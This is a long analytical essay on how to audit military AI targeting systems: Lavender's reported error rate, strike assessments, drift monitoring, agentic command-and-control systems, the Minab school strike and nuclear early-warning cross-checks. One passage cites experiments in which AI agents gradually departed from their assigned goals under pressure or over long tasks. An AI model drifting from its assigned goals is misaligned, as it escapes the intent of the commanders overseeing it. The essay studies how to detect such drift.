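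About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found the system 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same interviews, adds that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, had adjusted the algorithm during the first weeks and reached the 90 percent figure itself. The check falls short of an audit because the developer was evaluating its own product.

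A random sample of that size is a respectable method. If it had 300 people and 30 errors, the range would again be 6.6 to 13.4 percent. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people at its peak, so errors at that rate would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list. This range accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and other uncertainties are larger.

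The article leaves unclear what counted as "correct". In one passage, the 90 percent refers to a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10 percent were people who did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as a correct identification under the looser definition and as an error under the stricter one. An officer critical of Lavender asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, is an operative. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have approved the errors the model had learned from it.

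The definition of an error can affect the measured error rate more than the sample size does. *One note in three* (2026) examines medical notes that AI products write from doctors' consultations. The share of notes with a flagged fault rose from 28 to 97 percent when only the standard of review changed.

The threshold also changed. One officer told +972 that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Those people are more likely to have been marked wrongly, so a sample drawn at a higher threshold would understate the errors. The Guardian reports pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. Even if all of them were on the list of 37,000, they would have made up at most 81 percent of it. This estimate is rough, because the list also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and the membership estimates may be off, but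 it suggests that the 90 percent figure did not hold at every threshold.

The sample covered only people whom Lavender had selected, so it can't be used to assess the militants Lavender missed. Accuracy across the whole population would be a misleading measure, because with 30,000 fighters among 2.3 million residents, a program that marked nobody would be right about almost 99 percent of residents.

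The account also leaves out what evidence the checkers used, whether they saw Lavender's rating first, how many cases they could not resolve, and whether anyone drew a second sample later, as the system and the population changed. An average error rate would hide any pattern in the errors. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If that is right, checking who was carrying the phone might have prevented many of them.

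According to the officers, the army instead took the sample as a reason to skip individual checks. "You know that statistically it's fine," one of them said. A sample can estimate how many people are on a list by mistake, but it can't identify them, which is what matters for each person on the list.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the story. In its full response to the Guardian, the IDF denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and states that analysts must independently verify each target. The response mentions neither a sample nor an error rate, so it neither confirms nor specifically denies the reported check. +972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous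 people" by their similarity to known militants. He described ranking the results and setting a threshold, and said that people make the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial, although he was talking about an operation in 2021. There is little other public evidence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information on Lavender comes primarily from reporters' interviews with analysts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

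### Who decides what was really there

A sample is only as reliable as the answers the auditor scores it against, and armed forces mostly supply those answers themselves. The best evidence of how wrong those answers can be comes from air strikes that did not involve AI. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) investigated the US-led coalition's strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq. Khan and Gopal identified 103 strikes in three areas that the group had controlled and gave the coordinates to the coalition's analysts. They told Airwars that they had left out buildings damaged in other ways, such as by demolition.

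Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don't count and those who can't count* quotes a passage reporting that one in five of those strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Democracy Now! (2017) reported that the coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157. At that rate, fewer than one of the 103 strikes would be expected to have killed civilians, but the reporters found about twenty that did. The three areas may not have been typical of Iraq, but Khan pointed out that they did not include West Mosul and that the strikes came before the rules for calling in strikes were relaxed. She told Airwars that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 civilian deaths in the sample.

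Someone looking at a collapsed roof from the air can't see who was under it, and will probably start from the intelligence that justified the strike. Khan later reviewed 1,300 of the US military's civilian casualty assessments. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, she blamed mostly flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets. An auditor who had scored an AI system against such assessments would have rated it as highly accurate.

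In Gaza, the army reportedly stopped making these assessments for junior militants whom AI had marked, to save time. According to the +972 article, Israeli intelligence in earlier wars listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. After the army stopped doing this for junior militants, officers said, it did not know whether the target was dead. Without that information, nobody could have checked whether the 90 percent figure still held. Even *When Military Targeting of Hamas Combatants Was Misrepresented as Genocide*, which defends Israel's conduct, says that poor mortality data make it impossible to properly evaluate how accurate the targeting was.

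The error at Minab apparently came from the military's own records. An auditor who compared Maven's reported recommendation with the main database would have found the site listed as a naval facility and scored the strike as correct. According to US media reports relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese article on the Pentagon's investigation, the analyst's 2019 note was in a system not linked to that database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

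According to the same reports, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the United States had not publicly acknowledged this by late September. An auditor with the right clearance may have access on the first day to ground truth that the public gets late or never.

Another bias arises when a system's own output is used as the answer key. Suppose the army had scored its detector by whether analysts accepted each box. Over snow, they rejected 15 of the 18 wrong boxes, so the measured error rate would have been 30 percent instead of 36. If the analysts had grown to trust the detector and rejected only 3, the measured rate would have fallen to 6 percent, even though the detector had not improved. If the contractor then retrained the model on the accepted boxes, the next version would learn to label farm trucks as military vehicles.

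Even a sound error rate needs a baseline. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) suggests judging software that combines intelligence by comparing its errors with those of human experts. This comparison is especially useful when an enemy hides or deceives, because how much anyone could have known varies so much from case to case. It would also be the right way to test the view of one Lavender user, who said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

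### What would settle the question

An auditor can still estimate the error rate when some strikes can't be resolved, provided the auditor reports what is missing. Suppose investigators look into 300 randomly chosen strikes. They resolve 240, find that 12 of those hit the wrong target, and can't resolve the other 60. Leaving out the unresolved strikes gives an error rate of 5 percent. But the rate among all 300 could be as low as 4 percent, if every unresolved strike was right, or as high as 24 percent, if every one was wrong. The 60 may differ from the rest, since a strike that buried all the witnesses is harder to resolve than one on a truck in an open field. Better access to the sites would narrow this range, but sampling more strikes would not.

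Auditors can probably get a good estimate of the error rate of a detector that watches roads, even in wartime, because a second aircraft or a patrol can often go and look. The public evidence that they can do the same for lists of people is far weaker, and the Lavender check does not come close to establishing it.

An armed force could check its wartime estimate of a system's error rate by comparing it with a later one. During the fighting, it would write down what counts as an error, draw a random sample that included people or places the system had not flagged, and deposit its estimate with an outside auditor. Once the sites were accessible, perhaps a year later, investigators who had not seen the estimate would establish what had been there. If the two figures matched across several systems and campaigns, commanders would have good reason to trust wartime error rates. If they were as far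 apart as the two counts in Iraq, there would be a much stronger case for keeping such systems out of targeting until someone had tested them against independent evidence.

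## Detecting drift before it causes harm

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the air base there never engaged the missile. The battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours, and the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a timing error. The US Army had received evidence of the error two weeks earlier.

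After each radar contact, the Patriot's computer calculated where the Scud should appear next and discarded signals from outside that area, which engineers call the range gate. The calculation needed the time in seconds. The clock counted tenths of a second, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1, a number that never ends in binary, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer kept only 24 bits of it and so lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, and a Scud travels very fast:

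| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February, the US Army learned from data recorded by Israeli Patriot crews that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. The error grows in proportion to running time, so after 20 hours it would reach 50 percent, the point at which the system loses the missile. Army officials never made this calculation, according to GAO. They assumed that other crews did not run their Patriots for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not give a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there. Switching the computer off and on,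 which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

The Patriot had no built-in recorder. American crews could have collected the same evidence with portable recorders, but US commanders declined to attach them because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Patriot's fault was in the software from the start, so it was not drift in the machine-learning sense. The error it caused grew with use according to a simple formula. It had mattered little while armies used the Patriot as its designers intended, against aircraft in Europe and for a few hours at each site. A trained model has no such formula, so auditors have to infer from data whether it is getting worse.

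### What can change

Statisticians describe drift with three probabilities. Let x be the input, such as a picture of a patch of ground, and y the right answer, such as "military vehicle" or "no military vehicle". P(x) is how often each kind of picture turns up. P(y) is how common military vehicles are. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is how likely a patch that looks a certain way is to contain a military vehicle.

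In an input shift, such as the first snow of winter, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The correct label for a tank in snow is still "tank", even if the detector mislabels it.

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 suggest how large the effect can be. Air Force Times reported that Project Maven's models correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now a poor guide to current models, but they illustrate a problem with averages. Suppose a model is right 66 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in bad weather. If one picture in six comes from bad weather, it averages 60 percent. In a winter when half the pictures do, the average falls to 48 percent, even though the model's accuracy in each kind of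 weather is unchanged. An auditor who tracked only the average might order a new model when the commander needed a rule for using the existing one in bad weather.

A shift in class frequencies changes P(y), while vehicles and fields look the same as before. Take the detector that found 900 of 999 military vehicles on 100,000 patches of ground and drew another 100 boxes around other things. The enemy then withdraws nine-tenths of its vehicles. The detector finds about 90 of the remaining 100, but it still draws about 100 wrong boxes, because the tractors and sheds that fooled it have not gone anywhere. The share of boxes that are right drops from 90 percent to 47. In general,

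precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the share of patches with a military vehicle, r is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of other patches that it marks by mistake. Here r is 0.9, f is about 0.001, and π has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001.

An auditor can also estimate the number of vehicles from the number of boxes the detector draws. If the detector marks a share b of all patches, including a share r of those with vehicles and a share f of those without, then the share of patches with vehicles is π = (b − f) / (r − f). Here the number of boxes has dropped from 1,000 to 190, which gives an estimate of about 100 vehicles without anyone checking a picture. But the estimate assumes that r and f haven't changed since the last audit, and snow would probably change both.

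The third kind of drift, called concept drift, changes P(y|x), the right answer for a given input, as with the green trucks sold to farmers. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of how organisations monitor machine learning. It describes concept drift as the kind that usually does damage and is hard to detect. It also distinguishes natural changes from faults in the data supply, such as missing values or an altered field format. For a drone, such a fault could be a replacement camera with different colour settings.

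### Comparing two windows of time

Most drift monitors compare recent data with older data. A monitor for the army's detector might record the average brightness of each image and compare 200 images from October with 200 from January, with every image taken on a different flight.

The software uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the brightness of the October and January images. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of each month's images that are darker, then finds the level where the two shares differ most. In this example, the largest gap is at a shade of grey where 70 percent of the October images are darker but only 45 percent of the January ones, a difference of 0.25. With 200 images from each month, the gap would exceed 1.36 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.136, only about 5 percent of the time if nothing had changed. A gap of 0.25 is well over that, so the monitor raises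 an alert.

Adding images to each window lowers the limit at which the monitor raises an alert. With 20,000 images in each window, the limit falls to 0.0136, and a slight haze is enough to set off the alert. The test can show that a difference is real, but not whether it matters. An army therefore needs a second limit, based on how large a change has to be before the detector's error rate rises, and it can only set this limit using images with verified labels.

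The choice of the older window also matters. If the software always compares this week with last week, brightness can rise by one percentage point a week without setting off an alert, and after six months the total change is as large as the one between October and January. Comparing each week with the data from the last audit avoids this, because the baseline stays fixed at the conditions in which someone last confirmed that the detector worked.

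A single overall comparison can also miss a change confined to a small group of images. Leest and colleagues note that failures often occur in such groups and do not appear in overall figures. Monitoring each front, camera or type of terrain separately addresses this, but it multiplies the number of tests.

### The cost of looking often

Each test at the 5 percent significance level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If an army runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. It could reach 20 tests by running one check each weekday for four weeks, or by checking 20 cameras in one morning.

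The usual correction is to divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives each of 20 tests a rate of 0.25 percent. This brings the total risk of a false alarm back to about 5 percent, but it then takes a bigger change to trigger each test. The army also has to know in advance how many tests it will run, which it cannot because monitoring has no planned end.

A sequential test solves this by keeping a running score that an auditor may inspect at any time. For example, suppose analysts verify boxes one by one, at most 5 percent of boxes are allowed to be wrong, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has risen to about 15 percent. The score starts at 1. The auditor multiplies it by 0.15/0.05, which is 3, for each wrong box and by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, for each right box.

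If the true error rate is 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895, which is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Statisticians call such a score a test martingale. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in the 1930s that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check the score after every box, for years, and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

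The alarm would typically come after about ten verified boxes over snow, where 36 percent of the detector's boxes were wrong. Three wrong boxes among the first five would be enough to trigger it, since 3³ × 0.895² is 21.6. At an error rate of 15 percent, the alarm would take about 50 verified boxes.

If the true error rate is 8 percent, which is over the limit, this score tends to shrink and may never trigger the alarm. The auditor can guard against this by averaging several scores aimed at different error rates. The score also falls close to zero during a long period with few errors, so it reacts slowly when the error rate rises. One remedy is to start a new score at every box, add all the scores together, and raise the alarm when the total reaches, say, 1,000. On average, at least 1,000 boxes will then pass before a false alarm, although one becomes almost certain over a long enough service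 life.

The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right and that each new box has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, regardless of whether earlier boxes were wrong. Ten boxes around the same tractor violate the second assumption, because if one is wrong, the others probably are too. Someone also has to verify the boxes. At two a day, verifying 50 takes 25 days, and a unit in a force that adopts new models within 30 days of release may have replaced the detector by then.

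### Why input monitors mislead

Because verified labels are slow and expensive to obtain, many monitors track only the inputs. Leest and colleagues report from practitioners that an input shift can be harmless and that a system can fail without a detectable one.

They give an invented example from online retail. A model predicts which customers are about to leave, and the monitor raises an alert because younger users are suddenly visiting fewer pages. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers, the engineer can wait. If a rival's sale has changed what younger users do, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the data, the fault is in the data supply, and retraining on it would make things worse. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from outside the model to tell them apart, such as the marketing calendar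 and the error logs of the data supply.

An auditor of military AI would need weather reports, flight plans, camera maintenance records, software versions and intelligence about enemy movements. Even in companies, much of the comparable knowledge is informal. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often set alert rules by personal judgement and record the reasons only in chat messages or private notes. An army that rotates its staff would lose those reasons when the people who knew them left. Staff are also likely to stop reading alerts if too many turn out to be harmless.

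Failures without a shift in the inputs, like the one with the sold trucks, are the more serious problem because better statistics cannot fix them. A monitor that measures only the inputs x gives the same reading whenever P(x) is the same. Detecting the change requires information about the true label y, such as a verified sample, a patrol report, or the time since anyone last confirmed that the trucks belonged to the enemy.

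An enemy also has reason to cause drift. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian quoted in Air Force Times, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Camouflage changes the images, so an input monitor may notice a new pattern of netting, but it is much less likely to notice camouflage that makes a tank look like an ordinary hedge.

### Agents that change without an update

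Comparing windows of images makes sense for a detector, which processes every image the same way, but an AI agent chooses its own sources, retains information from earlier tasks, and may take dozens of steps to reach one recommendation. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

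Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what such a promise can rest on. They took 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions:

1. Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class.
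2. Testers can specify the inputs in advance.
3. The set of connected tools and databases stays fixed.
4. Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process.
5. A test result holds until somebody declares a change to the system.
6. The system's objective stays fixed.
7. A component behaves in the full system as it did when tested alone.
8. A human operator can follow the system and intervene in time.

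They inferred from the documents, a dozen interviews and the research literature that agents weaken all eight, but they ran no tests on agents. Classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps.

The assumption most relevant to drift is that a test result holds until somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. The agent stores its own inferences alongside observations without marking which is which. By the third watch, its inference that a radar contact is a fishing boat might look like a lookout's report. The agent now behaves differently from the version that passed the tests, but nobody has installed anything, so the configuration records show no change and no rule requires a new test. Wiping its memory at every watch would restore the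 tested version, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose.

To detect drift, testers first need to know how much the agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed. They run it many times on the same task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and record each step. The spread of the results is the normal range. It can be wide because each step affects the next. If an agent makes its usual choice 97 percent of the time at each of 20 steps, it will follow its usual path from start to finish only 54 percent of the time. Two staffs could give it the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake.

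Variation from one run to the next can hide real effects. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than this variation. They also warn that a steady overall success rate can hide severe instability on individual tasks.

Once the agent is in service, a monitor can compare its recent behaviour with its normal range: which tools it uses, in what order, how often, and at what cost. One 2025 framework, MI9, does this partly with the Mann–Whitney test, a standard comparison of two samples. Like the brightness test, the Mann–Whitney test is designed to be run once, so a force that ran it every day would have to correct for the repetition.

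When the monitor raises an alert, investigators can replay the mission in a closed environment. Software records every answer the agent receives from its model, tools and databases during the mission, then feeds the same answers back during the replay. Investigators can change one answer at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They can also change or delete individual notes in the agent's memory, and compare the results with a copy of the agent that has no memory. If the odd behaviour disappears when they delete one note, that note is a likely cause. But replay reproduces only what the software recorded, so the recording software must be in place before the mission.

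The army can check for drift more continuously by keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests, with its original model, settings and starting memory. It regularly gives this copy a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent received. If their responses differ by more than the normal range, the fielded agent's accumulated memory has probably changed its behaviour.

There are practical difficulties, some of which Richard and colleagues don't discuss. The fielded agent picked its own sources, so the frozen copy may try to retrieve a document that nobody recorded. The army also needs the right to keep running an old model after the vendor has moved on to a newer one. A difference between the copies doesn't show which is right, since the frozen copy may be out of date after six months of war.

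### When adaptation looks like drift

Commanders want an agent that responds to events. Richard and colleagues give the example of one that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. Such an agent might move a bridge from fifth priority to first because new intelligence shows enemy armour heading for it, or because the agent has gradually come to misread what the commander wants. The output is the same in both cases, and lower levels of command reassign their units either way. Military testers have no agreed criterion for telling the two apart, and the measures researchers have proposed are at an early stage.

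The same review cites experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals under pressure from their environment, or simply over long tasks. The experiments were not military trials, so they show that drift can occur but do not indicate how often it would in a military headquarters.

Investigators could replay Tuesday's decision without the new intelligence. If the bridge stays in first place, the intelligence did not cause the change, and something in the agent's memory or its reading of the orders probably did. If the bridge drops back to fifth, the intelligence was the cause, but it may still have been a bad reason. For example, an agent that changes its priorities at every rumour of armour is responding to events, but wrongly. Someone who knows the commander's intent has to judge whether the reason was good, and needs a written version of that intent from before the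 change. Investigators would have to repeat the decision many times both with and without the intelligence, because a single pair of runs might differ by chance.

### The warnings before the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 appears to be a case of concept drift in a database. The building became a school but the military's record of it stayed the same, so anyone monitoring the record for changes would have found none.

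The record's age, however, was a usable warning sign. If one building in fifty changed its use each year, about 13 percent of seven-year-old records would be wrong, even if all of them had been right at first. That rate is invented, but an army could estimate the real one by rechecking a random sample of its old records. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about out-of-date intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to reverify the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

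If the sources are right, both the army at Dhahran and the planners of the Iran campaign carried on after people or software had detected the danger in time, so better statistics would not have helped either of them.

According to a letter to Hegseth dated 24 July (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), the outdated information reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school was on preselected lists of "verified targets". Someone had therefore presumably checked the site, and the date of that check would be one of the most useful facts to have.

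The role of AI is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and suspected an ordinary human mistake. According to the Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the site, which is compatible with both accounts because a program can recommend a target that people had already put on a list. None of these accounts establishes whether a model selected the school, moved it up a list, or merely displayed it.

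Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is part of a larger targeting process. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes, and reports that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Even if the software made no error, it could have contributed by leaving planners less time to ask for that comparison. This is only a possibility, because nobody has yet published a timeline of how planners handled the target.

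The official inquiry could supply one. According to Egypt Independent, an officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and, lawmakers say, submitted a first version in April, which Central Command then held on to. By mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on leaks to learn who bypassed the warnings, whether Maven displayed them, and whether any model ranked the target.

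### Testing monitors on past campaigns

An armed force could measure how much warning its monitors give by running them on data from a past campaign. It would need the archived video, records and software versions, along with investigators' later findings about what was really there. US acquisition rules set no threshold for drift, so the force would have to choose its own limit on the system's error rate before the trial. The monitor would then process the archive one day at a time, without access to later data. Testers would record when the monitor first raised an alarm, when the error rate passed the limit, and when the first unintended action followed.

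A monitor's lead time means little without its number of false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every day will give early warning of any failure. The lead time also has to be long enough for a remedy to work. At Dhahran the Army had 14 days' warning, but the new software took 15 days to arrive. A restart took at most 90 seconds, so even an hour's warning would have been enough if the crew had known to restart the system.

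Testers would need a live exercise to test agents, because an old archive doesn't record what the agents would have asked for. They could plant a false note in one agent's memory, give another agent real news that ought to change its plans, and measure how often the staff could tell which agent had the false note. If the staff did little better than chance, commanders would have to limit how long an agent may keep its memory between tests.

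The most informative figure for target records is the number of other targets in the first days of the Iran campaign that carried the same warning as the school, and the Pentagon's logs may already contain it. Staff could have checked all of those targets before the war began if there were only a few dozen, but if most of the list carried the warning, it gave commanders almost no help in choosing which ones to check.

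## Whether cross-checks fail together

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and they can't check in person. The United States therefore uses two kinds of instrument to detect the same attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars pick up the missile itself. Under the rule of "dual phenomenology", two different sources must confirm an attack before the US military launches a retaliatory strike, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*.

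The rule is useful because the two instruments give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight glinting off high clouds can resemble a rocket motor, but radar won't find anything there moving along a missile's path. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit can look like a missile on radar, but its motor isn't burning. Auditors hope for the same benefit from any cross-check, whether it pairs a camera with a thermal sensor or one language model with another. If the second checker fails on the same cases as the first, it adds much less than its own test score suggests.

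### Five alarms in eight months

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes two routes for warning data. From a bunker in Colorado, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed data from all the sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles from submarines, also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at the Pentagon could therefore compare the data from these sensors with the output of NORAD's computers.

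Officers dismissed most alarms quickly. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about detections that might threaten North America. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five alarms that went further, to a conference of senior military officials. (Hart and Goldwater count four, leaving out 6 June.)

| Date | Cause | What showed there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a falling rocket body and reported a launch | Neither report gives this |
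| 9 November 1979 | Test data simulating a mass attack got into the live warning computer | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet missiles on a training launch seemed able to reach North America | Impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | Direct data from the sensors, and displays that contradicted each other |
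| 6 June 1980 | The same chip, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault | Direct data from the sensors |

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a mass attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. Brown wrote that ruling out an attack took less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight.

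*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes Robert Gates's account of an aide phoning Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then phoning again to report 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

A 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 alarms. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's displays showed two missiles and then many more, and its bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD's own staff had no sign of a launch, the posts were seeing different numbers, and the direct sensor data showed no missiles.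 In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the command centres had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

In November and in June, the fault was in equipment that processed or relayed the data, and officers could reach the sensors by a path that bypassed it. If NORAD's messages had been their only source, two kinds of sensor would not have helped, because both kinds of data would have come through the same machine. To judge whether two sources are independent, auditors have to trace each one from the sensor to the screen.

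Two sensors can also both be right without resolving the uncertainty. In the March alarm, Soviet missiles really were in the air, so a satellite and a radar could both have confirmed them, but it was unclear where they would land. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that for a few minutes the possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Similarly, a camera and a thermal sensor can agree that a truck is there without establishing whose truck it is.

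### What the GAO found

GAO attributed the November and June alarms to procedural errors and to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater had complained about slow rules for buying computers, but GAO found no link between those rules and the alarms. The computer system did have wider problems. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had worked on it, and NORAD had to use a standard military computer that lacked the capacity for the job.

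By the time GAO reported, NORAD had a separate $16 million test centre so that nobody would need to run test data on the live system again. It had also given its line-check messages a different format from attack warnings and added a display that let its officers see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not do. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, who used to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct data first under most conditions.

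GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense free NORAD from the standard computers and support its plans for replacements and a reliable power supply. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. That weakens a cross-check, because two posts may disagree only because their computers process the same data differently. NORAD had expected its new computers by 1988, but GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of five modernisation programmes was operational after almost eight years.

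The Soviet Union had less to compare when its new warning satellites reported several American launches on 26 September 1983. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, held back the alert because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. His reasoning was sound, but it depended on the error being small, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the glint had produced hundreds of false detections. The Soviet Union apparently later added satellites in another orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle. The second angle helps against sunlight, but a fault common to all the infrared sensors could still affect both views.

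### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 percent of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.25 percent of the errors (0.05 × 0.05).

Statisticians measure how far two checkers depart from independence with a correlation, r. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. To calculate it, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If each checker misses a share p of errors, its scores have a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two checkers' scores is the share of errors that both miss, minus p². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so

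share that both miss = p² + rp(1 − p).

With p at 0.05 and r at 0.5, both checkers miss 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 2.6 percent, of errors. That is about ten times the share that two independent checkers would miss. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 50. An independent second checker would catch all but two or three of those, but the correlated one misses 26. It catches fewer than half of the errors the first checker missed, even though it catches 95 percent of errors when tested alone. A correlation of just 0.1 would nearly triple the share that both miss.

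In the test report for each checker, the contractor gives p but usually has no reason to give r. An auditor with only the two reports can't work out how good the pair is.

### The price of requiring agreement

In that example, an objection from either checker was enough to catch an error. A rule that both sensors must confirm an attack has the opposite effect on misses, because either sensor can now prevent a response by failing to see the threat. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet periods:

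| Rule for raising the alarm | Real threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Either is enough, errors independent | 0.25% | 2% |
| Either is enough, correlation 0.5 | 2.6% | 1.5% |

If two sensors make independent errors, requiring them to agree nearly doubles the missed threats compared with using one sensor, but it cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, which is often a good trade. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring agreement increases missed threats by about 50% and only halves false alarms.

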